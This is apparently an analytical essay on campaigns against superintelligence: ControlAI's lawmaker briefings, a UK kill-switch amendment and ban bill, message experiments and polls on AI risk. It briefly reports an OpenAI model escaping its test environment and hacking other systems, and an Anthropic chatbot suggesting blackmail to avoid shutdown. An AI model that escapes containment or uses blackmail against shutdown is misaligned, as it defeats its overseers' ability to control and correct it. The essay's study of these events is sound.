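Briefings have also worked in Canada. Samuel Buteau, ControlAI's only employee there, met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. A cross-party group of Canadian MPs signed a statement, and Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, listed himself and Buteau among the witnesses, along with Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the physicist Max Tegmark (Andrea, 2026). A hearing is better evidence than a signature because a committee has to spend time on the subject and ask questions in public. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

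In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in about nine months and met aides from more than 90 congressional offices. That is about 20 members per staff-year, compared with 133 lawmakers per staff-year in Canada. American legislators mostly send an aide, who may not pass the argument on. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, including Germany.

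Miotti presents these results as the beginning of a longer process. He argues that countries will make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence only if their leaders have "genuine understanding and conviction", and that informed governments could then form a coalition and enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions. Understanding and conviction are a much higher standard than a signature, and only the British campaign is old enough to show whether signatures lead towards them.

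### From signatures to legislation

The first attempt at legislation was new clause 12, or NC12, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would have let ministers acquire "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems. Ministers could have used these powers only if someone's network was compromised, an AI system was at least partly responsible, and the result threatened catastrophe, such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment for a shutdown and practise using it.

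The clause, as given in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), mentions superintelligence only at the end, as one of the subjects ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. Miotti said the powers would also help if someone were building superintelligence on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful, because the clause applies only if the AI system behind the emergency is already available to many people in the UK or to operators of essential services. This would seem to leave out a dangerous system that a company was still testing in private.

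Eleven MPs from three parties backed NC12, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. Even if all eleven had signed ControlAI's statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. The government didn't endorse NC12. When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, NC12 was among dozens of proposed changes. MPs voted on only three and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 wasn't one of the three. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote and went to the Lords. By August, Baroness Kidron had proposed a change to find out whether the bill covered chatbots at all, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

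NC12 therefore failed without a vote, so ControlAI's other supporters never had to choose between their party and the statement they had signed.

Sobel then went much further, introducing a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

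Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November.

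This letter is the best evidence for Alfour's claim that small public actions lead to larger ones. ControlAI's original statement asked for binding regulation without specifying what kind. The letter named a bill that would ban something several large companies are trying to build. Assuming everyone who signed the letter had already signed the statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters agreed to a harder request within four months. But some of the signatories may have been new, and AI was in the news for other reasons in the summer of 2026, so the letter's support can't all be attributed to the briefings.

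Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to call for restrictions on superintelligent AI in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). On 19 November he was due to lead what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first debate on the subject in the main chamber. Burnham had by then called the UK "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that his government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address. After nearly two years, ControlAI had made superintelligence a subject that British politicians discuss openly, but it hadn't yet changed the law.

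### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

Two years is not long in politics, so other campaigns are a useful comparison. In the same assessment, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent history. They recommend that donors give it more money.

They also declare an obvious conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded and belong to their group, ControlAI commented on a draft, and much of the data came from ControlAI. They published the work in parts so that others could criticise it. Their figures are detailed enough to allow some different calculations, which give less flattering results.

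| Campaign | What MPs signed | MPs | Duration | MPs per year | All signatures per parliamentary staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence and binding regulation | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Support for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
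| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

The ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about how many people each campaign had working on Parliament. ControlAI recruited MPs at the same annual rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Per member of staff, it appears to have done better than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but its figure falls within Zero Hour's range. Zero Hour also had more volunteers, whose work the column doesn't include.

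The remaining five campaigns are harder to use. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 people in two months, but they were local councillors, and Greenpeace's 223,737 pledges came from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups it has supported over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network asks its MPs to accept some broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a set of Conservative MPs who wrote letters to a newspaper. Calling all of these "signatures" hides how much the burden on the person signing varied.

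Even among the four in the table, it is hard to say who made the most demanding request. lgonza rates signing a parliamentary motion as a low commitment and publicly backing a specific bill as a high one. ControlAI's statement is rated "high" although it doesn't name a bill, the same rating given to Zero Hour's supporters, who did back a specific bill.

ControlAI did have a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. When Zero Hour started, Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. But lgonza could find only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began. Getting 46 MPs to endorse an idea most of them had never heard of may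 well be more impressive than getting 87 to endorse one most of their voters already held.

The Big Ask is the most instructive comparison because it shows that weak commitments can lead to strong laws, though in this case with a great deal of public pressure behind them. Friends of the Earth asked for a binding national climate law in 2005, when no country had one. MPs could show support by signing a motion, which committed them to very little. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. By then, around 200,000 people had written to their MPs and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign.

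### How much a signature is worth

A commenter replied sceptically to Alfour's essay after going through the list of signatories, which then had 112 names. By the commenter's count, only 35 were MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords, which has much less power, or in the devolved legislatures. The commenter then picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on other subjects, such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. Even Lake's Facebook page had only one post about meeting ControlAI. The commenter guessed that no MP counted an AI takeover among their five most important issues.

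The same commenter pointed to the motion on chatbots and mental harm, which 33 MPs signed. If a motion on a different AI worry attracted almost as many names, perhaps quite a few MPs dislike AI in general and will sign most things critical of it. Two debates in the Lords didn't impress the commenter either, since the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

Alfour replied that the critic had misread the essay's purpose. He was answering experts who had said that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and superintelligence, not giving a full account of ControlAI's impact, and he thought 112 signatures were enough to prove those experts wrong. That is a fair reply to them, but the signatures don't support his other claim, that his approach works better than the more cautious projects other organisations pursue, such as funding government testing or improving safety evaluations.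 The critic noticed that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. At least one of ControlAI's successes therefore depended on the kind of technical work that Alfour's essay rates below briefings.

Another commenter doubted that information was enough to pass a costly law, and had called signing a vague statement a "fake" action and passing such a law a "real" one. Alfour answered that this distinction didn't commit the commenter to much, since the world already had the statements and still lacked the laws. He wanted a distinction that would help him design the next steps, and he thought it would have to be based on more than real actions being hard or not having happened yet.

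A politician's action may count as real to the extent that they give something up by taking it. A backbencher who signs ControlAI's statement gives up a few minutes. Sponsoring an amendment that the government opposes uses up some goodwill with ministers, and voting against the party line may lose them a promotion. The People's Pledge partly passed this test, since 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders in October 2011 to vote for a referendum, although many of them had wanted one for years. ControlAI's supporters haven't faced such a vote.

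The critic's guess about priorities has become less plausible since the exchange. Sobel has now sponsored both an amendment and a bill. On 2 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he named two types of national emergency that Britain should prepare for, one involving climate and nature and the other AI and data centres. It seems reasonable to count AI among his five main issues, and probably among Lake's too. Two committed MPs are enough to get a bill introduced and a debate held, but far too few to pass legislation.

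### How rare conviction is among the powerful

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by CeSIA director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they keep pushing when it costs them something or leaves them isolated. Segerie defines political will as the number of people at each level among those who write, enforce and explain policy.

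A politician's signature on ControlAI's statement can show that they have reached Level 0, since the statement's first paragraph is about what serious people have said. Some signatories have gone further, but their signatures alone don't show it.

Segerie thinks many influential people haven't reached Level 0. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international forums were below it, and his typical meeting with a senior official starts there. National legislatures are somewhat better. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. Segerie says this number has doubled every five and a half months, although a rise from a handful in early 2023 to 40 suggests a doubling time closer to a year. He puts only about three members at Level 3. His examples are Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who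 proposed mandatory testing for loss of control, and Bernie Sanders. Hawley did so while his own party's administration favored the opposite approach.

CeSIA also collected the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Word searches miss people who describe the same danger differently, and Segerie later added that about 7% of the submissions discussed loss of control in some form. Still, more than nine in ten of these organisations did not discuss it, although they cared enough about AI policy to write to the UN.

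These figures fit Alfour's claim that most people in power haven't heard the argument. Segerie's counts from Congress and the UN submissions are easier to check than his impressions of private conversations.

Segerie is much less optimistic than Alfour about what a single meeting can do. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 53rd percentile. Since even a good conversation with a voter does so little, he expects "almost nothing" from half an hour with a minister's adviser who has twenty other priorities. He recommends that several independent people raise the problem repeatedly, because officials take it more seriously when they keep hearing about it from different people.

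Nearly half of ControlAI's uncommitted politicians sign after one meeting, even though single conversations with voters barely work. One reason may be that voters usually already have an opinion on the issues canvassers raise, while many lawmakers have none on superintelligence, so a first conversation can have a larger effect. Another is probably that people can sign a statement without changing their attitudes very much. Both explanations suggest that ControlAI should treat the signature as the start of its work with a politician, and that second and third meetings matter more than the high signing rate implies.

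Segerie also wants to reach different people from ControlAI, namely the 100 to 1,000 around the top of government, such as ministers' advisers and leading journalists. He focuses on them because a president or prime minister tends to reflect the views of those nearby, and because a law depends on the office that enforces it. ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers and peers, while ministers have mostly met AI companies. Backbenchers can force a debate, but under a government with a secure majority they can't pass a ban that ministers oppose, and the refusal of Sobel's bill is an example.

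### What would show that briefings change votes

ControlAI could learn a good deal just by publishing how many politicians it invited, how many accepted, how many signed, how many of those later gave a speech, sponsored an amendment or voted for one, and how many were still active a year later. The last figure matters because a list of supporters can shrink quickly. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

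But even a complete funnel wouldn't show that the briefings caused anything, because the MPs who accept a meeting may be the ones who would have supported regulation anyway. ControlAI can't meet everyone at once, so it could test the effect fairly by putting all the members of a legislature in random order, inviting the first half this year and the second half next year, and comparing how the two halves behave before the second half is invited. The comparison would have to include the people who refused a meeting, since leaving them out would bring back the original problem.

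The comparison also needs a recorded vote on something politically risky to support. Suppose that 600 legislators face a vote on a superintelligence clause that their party leaders oppose, and that 5% would support it without a briefing. Suppose also that a quarter of the 300 invited to a briefing accept, and that attending makes them 20 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Then about 30 of the 300 invited members would vote for the clause, compared with about 15 of the 300 uninvited. A difference that large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. If briefings had half that effect, a single vote probably wouldn't reveal it, and ControlAI would have to combine results from several votes or countries.

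It is too late to randomize the order of invitations properly in Britain, where ControlAI has already written to every lawmaker. But ControlAI plans to expand to the rest of the G7, and randomizing the order would take almost no effort in a country where it has no contacts yet.

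## What messages about AI risk do to public opinion

Lawmakers answer to voters, so advocates also need to know how the public responds to warnings about AI. Results from experiments, surveys and focus groups appear contradictory. News about AI catastrophe makes people rate catastrophe as more likely, but extinction came last in two large tests of which messages would get people to act.

### How a message experiment works

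In a message experiment, researchers randomly assign a few hundred or a few thousand people to groups. One group might read about extinction and another about job losses, while a control group reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the text. A poll can't show that reading about extinction makes people worry more, since people who were already worried may be more likely to read about it.

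The questions can cover four outcomes. Belief is how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, and concern is how much it bothers them. Support for a policy means favouring a particular rule. Willingness to act means being prepared to sign a petition, write to a representative or change one's vote. People can easily have one without the others. Noah Wilson cites older American polling in which 67% of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, while 72% worried about AI risks little or not at all. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% held both views.

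### What headlines about catastrophe change

Critics of the extinction argument often say that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic, which was either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the style similar across groups.

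Participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise that much if about a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance. With a 5% false-positive rate, three or four of those would appear significant even if the headlines had no effect.

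So the effect is modest, and it is mainly on what people think AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi realised that their question combined how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, and they later added separate questions, including one about what would happen "within the next ten years". Another weakness is that the control group read nothing, so some of the difference may come from reading anything alarming about AI.

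There was no consistent sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Present harms remained the bigger worry even among people who had just read about the end of humanity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result against the distraction claim and argues that people should generally assume such claims are false.

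Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the change in belief may have lasted a year or only a few hours. This matters for campaigners, who need people to remember the message on election day.

### Longer explanations and real events

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was closer than five headlines to the kind of explanation advocates have in mind. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions from the audience. Attendees answered the same survey before and after, and 89 completed both. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or about three people.

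The survey had no control group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The survey is more useful for showing which attendees changed their minds. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. This fits the view that a first explanation has the largest effect, and suggests advocates shouldn't expect even a good talk to convert people who already know the arguments.

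The kind of evidence matters as well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial while they listened to a script, so the researchers could see which sentences persuaded them and which put them off. In the first round, participants heard that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

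For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants stopped seeing catastrophic risk as fearmongering. The result should worry advocates who rely on lists of eminent signatories. A conservative voter may see such a list as only rich men talking about their own products, though it may impress a lawmaker who wants to know whether the subject is respectable.

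Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, though, and it changed several things between rounds. The second script admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the incident alone. In the experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It beat stories taken from news reports, which complicates the idea that people need a real event.

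### Messages that get people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety. The team wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Each message appeared in roughly 3,500 of the about 16,000 questions, which is plenty to rank the messages.

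Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and ranked no higher than fourth in any, a position it reached among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would move people to contact their representatives. There was no control group, and respondents were predicting what would move them, which people aren't always good at. Three messages per theme is also very few. Without a single line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality, the mental health theme would have scored about average. A better sentence about extinction might have scored higher, but that theme did poorly across so many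 groups that wording probably doesn't explain everything.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring behaviour. Its director's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities worry about AI and want it regulated, but few join a campaign or put pressure on politicians. The group then tested 11 arguments in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which it summarises in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Environmental damage increased willingness to act the most, scoring 100 on the trial's index, compared with 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction, which came last. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

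That signature is better evidence than a promise, but comparing arguments by their signing rates requires large groups. If the trial divided people evenly, about 315 read each argument. With a signing rate near 25%, two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Social Change Lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. It randomised the arguments but not the emotions, so anger may make people act, or people inclined to act may be quicker to get angry.

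The two tests gave different results on jobs. The American test had no environmental theme, so we can't tell whether the environment would have done best there too. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also noticed that people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of politics as the remedy and saw retraining as their own responsibility. A data centre, by contrast, needs planning permission, which the local council can refuse.

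### Why the results seem to conflict

Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition for AI rules without prompting, 14% would sign after reading about extinction, and 20% would sign after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message works, but a ranking of the two messages would put it below the jobs message. Both results would be correct, and a campaigner who had seen only one might make a poor decision.

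Belief and salience can also change separately. Someone who reads Hoes and Gilardi's headlines may decide that AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe and still vote on the cost of housing. That voter may sincerely want society to do more to prevent extinction but almost never think about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought that preventing extinction deserved far more of society's resources than it gets. The American median for the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%.

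People can also support action on AI without being persuaded that it could cause a catastrophe. A resident who signs a petition against a data centre because of its water use has taken political action on AI without learning anything about superintelligence. In Engagious's first round, participants backed six policies, including government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This result is more encouraging for advocates of those policies than for advocates of a ban on superintelligence, because voters who support testing for reasons other than catastrophe have no obvious reason to accept something much more costly.

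### Whether to lead with extinction

Some advocates conclude that they should open with a harm the listener already cares about and bring up extinction risk later. They argue that industry lobbyists do best when the public isn't paying attention, so safety rules will need the support of many voters. Warnings about extinction haven't won that support, but concerns about chatbots that harm children and data centres that push up electricity bills have started to. Many of the rules people want in response, such as independent audits and testing before release, would also help reduce the risk of extinction.

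Trippenbach and colleagues add three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They warn their colleagues in AI safety that people who were moved by the extinction argument are probably unusual. But they concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI, and Hoes and Gilardi's results count somewhat against the first. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated catastrophe as more likely after reading news about it, while a strong tendency to reject reminders of death should have had the opposite effect.

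The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample to the theory, since it was about nuclear war and did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had themselves lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, extinction from AI may become easier to talk about as more real incidents occur, and the 2025 ranking could already be out of date.

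Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks the extinction argument is wrong, objects in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he compares these organisations to oil companies, which he says spread fear of nuclear power and contributed to millions of deaths from air pollution. His criticism is fair when someone campaigns about water use and privately cares only about superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to someone who worries about both and says so. Engagious's recommended script, for instance, starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the incident and then to future dangers, including AI as a threat to humanity, and ends with the rules it wants from government.

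A more practical objection is that people drawn in by campaigns about nearer harms may never get to the larger risk. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such campaigns could end with parental controls and content warnings. They hope for something like the history of environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda, but they call this comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. Samin's warning about laws that solve the wrong problem applies here. These tests were also on the general public, not on lawmakers like the British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement. An advocate who has half an hour with a lawmaker can start with the larger risk.

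The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, recommends a different opening. The checklist in its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) starts with a plain explanation of how AI works. Communicators should then distinguish AI from human thinking, because this makes people less fatalistic. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends stressing that people are involved in AI's design and use, so that the public sees it can influence the technology. This advice is mostly for people who work on bias and accountability, and it could be awkward for someone whose main point is that AI may soon outthink us. But the point about fatalism is a good one, because people who conclude that everyone will die and nothing can stop it have no reason to act.

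The tests suggest that opening with a nearer harm works better when the aim is to get large numbers of people to sign or turn up. They give no reason to leave extinction out, since mentioning it doesn't seem to weaken other worries. A better experiment would show one group a message about jobs followed by one about extinction, show a second group the same messages in reverse order, and show a third group only the message about jobs. It would then ask everyone again a month later about all four outcomes.

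### Videos that don't ask for anything

Advocates have meanwhile reached far more of the public than any experiment has. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who already make popular videos, which required 60% of what they posted to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, has funded 30 projects of this kind. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million.

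Views measure attention, which isn't one of the four outcomes. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. Nobody knows what its viewers believed afterwards. Hank Green, who presented the sponsored SciShow episode, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

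Critics complain that such videos seldom end by asking viewers to take political action. They say that AI in Context, a YouTube channel with millions of views, directs viewers to a newsletter rather than to their representatives. They make a similar point about the creators' bootcamp described in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, whose organisers reportedly judged success by views per dollar. In the critics' view, the videos worry many people but give them nothing to do. FrameWorks would presumably agree, since the last step in its checklist is to direct people towards public action and shared solutions.

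The complaint is reasonable, but adding a request might not achieve very much. If one in every thousand viewers of ControlAI's 1.6-million-view video had written to a British politician, they would have sent 1,600 messages. ControlAI's subscribers had to send more than 10,000 to win five to ten signatures, so at the same rate the video would have produced about one. The video's main value, if it has any, is more likely that viewers find the subject less strange when a candidate or a friend brings it up. That would be worth measuring, and it wouldn't be hard to survey viewers a few weeks later alongside similar people who hadn't seen the video.

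### What the polls measure

Polls show what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to come up with possible causes of extinction themselves. *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,911 British adults, asked directly about several effects of AI.

| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
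|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | To list, unprompted, the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI, 58% climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons |
| Seismic Foundation, five countries, June 2025 | Whether AI's effects on jobs and on relationships concern them | 57% for jobs, 60% for relationships |
| Gallup, United States, October 2025 | Whether they want rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% did |
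| Gallup, United States, 2026 | Whether they would support an AI data centre in their local area | 71% opposed it, 48% strongly |
| *UK Compass*, Britain, 2026 | Whether AI will reduce the number of available jobs | 74% thought so |

Prompting makes a large difference to how many people express concern about AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when a pollster raises the possibility. Far fewer would raise it themselves, if the British figure of 9% is a guide. The comparison isn't exact, because someone can fear losing control of AI without expecting extinction, and AI was competing with climate change and nuclear war for three places in the British results.

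It is harder to establish how public concern about AI has changed than how high it is. Some campaigners say that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, attributing the figure to Seismic. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw partly on Seismic's own survey, describe concern as steady. Such a large drop probably reflects, in part, differences in wording, and the only way to find out is to ask similar samples the same question. The Seismic and Gallup polls also predate September 2026, when politicians in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence, so they can't show whether the bills changed anyone's mind.

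Support for regulating AI is broad, but the issue is a low priority for the public. Seismic's respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator can therefore vote against AI rules, despite the 80% support in Gallup's poll, and expect to lose few votes. Local data centres may be an exception. More of Gallup's respondents opposed them than opposed nuclear power stations (53%), and opposition extended across Republicans, Democrats and independents.

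*UK Compass* argues that ranking AI as a separate issue misses how people experience it. Voters encounter AI when an algorithm sets a price, screens a job application or decides who sees a doctor first, and many of them don't call it AI. If so, some of the political energy advocates are looking for already exists under other names, but it concerns prices and waiting lists and has very little to do with extinction.

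## Why some informed opponents do not change their minds

Most people in those experiments and polls had thought little about AI catastrophe before a researcher asked about it. The lawmaker whom the advocate in Washington might campaign against has heard the argument and still votes no. He may be a fixed opponent, someone who won't be persuaded by further argument in the time available. But his vote alone doesn't prove that, because people remain unpersuaded for at least four reasons, some of them good.

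### Four causes of resistance

A lawmaker may start from different assumptions than advocates do. If he thinks the world changes slowly, he will see each new AI model as another product launch. If this is why he disagrees, he should be able to repeat the case for worry accurately and say which step he rejects, and he should change his mind if that step turns out to be true.

A member of Congress who understands the argument may still oppose it because he has a financial or career interest. Perhaps an AI company is building a data centre in his district, or he hopes to work in the industry after leaving Congress. If so, he will probably raise a new objection whenever someone answers the last one, without changing his conclusion. He will probably become more flexible if the interest disappears.

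Group loyalty keeps some informed opponents from changing their minds. If a politician's party thinks of AI safety as the other party's cause, he will lose friends and perhaps a primary election by supporting it. Evidence is unlikely to matter much to him, but he will probably change his position quickly once leaders he trusts have changed theirs.

Finally, an informed opponent may reasonably doubt speculative arguments. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and confident predictions about new technology have often been wrong. Such a person should respond to demonstrations rather than to more theory. He may also be right. Advocates have a motive to call him unpersuadable, because it saves them from asking whether their argument is weak.

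### What people said against the 2023 statement

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, an early study by Rethink Priorities, sorts objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement by theme. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, and about 31% disagreed.

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | Typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
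| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change and nuclear war are more pressing |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The risk is overblown, though AI may do other harm |
| AI isn't dangerous yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | It has no emotions or consciousness |

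The most common objection was to the statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities points out that some people who rejected the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk. Other objections rest on mistakes, such as the belief that AI does only what people program it to do. An advocate could correct this by explaining that companies train their models on data and don't program each behaviour, but the researchers left open whether the correction would reduce anyone's opposition. A person who said in 2023 that AI wasn't dangerous yet might answer differently today.

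None of these themes involves financial interest or party loyalty, but people seldom give those as their reasons. Most respondents also hadn't studied the subject, so their answers are better evidence of first reactions than of the views people would still hold after a long argument.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best direct test of whether argument changes informed people's minds. In its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away. Participants could earn money for writing persuasive explanations.

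According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts' median estimates were a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with the superforecasters' 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and superforecasters gave about 2%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

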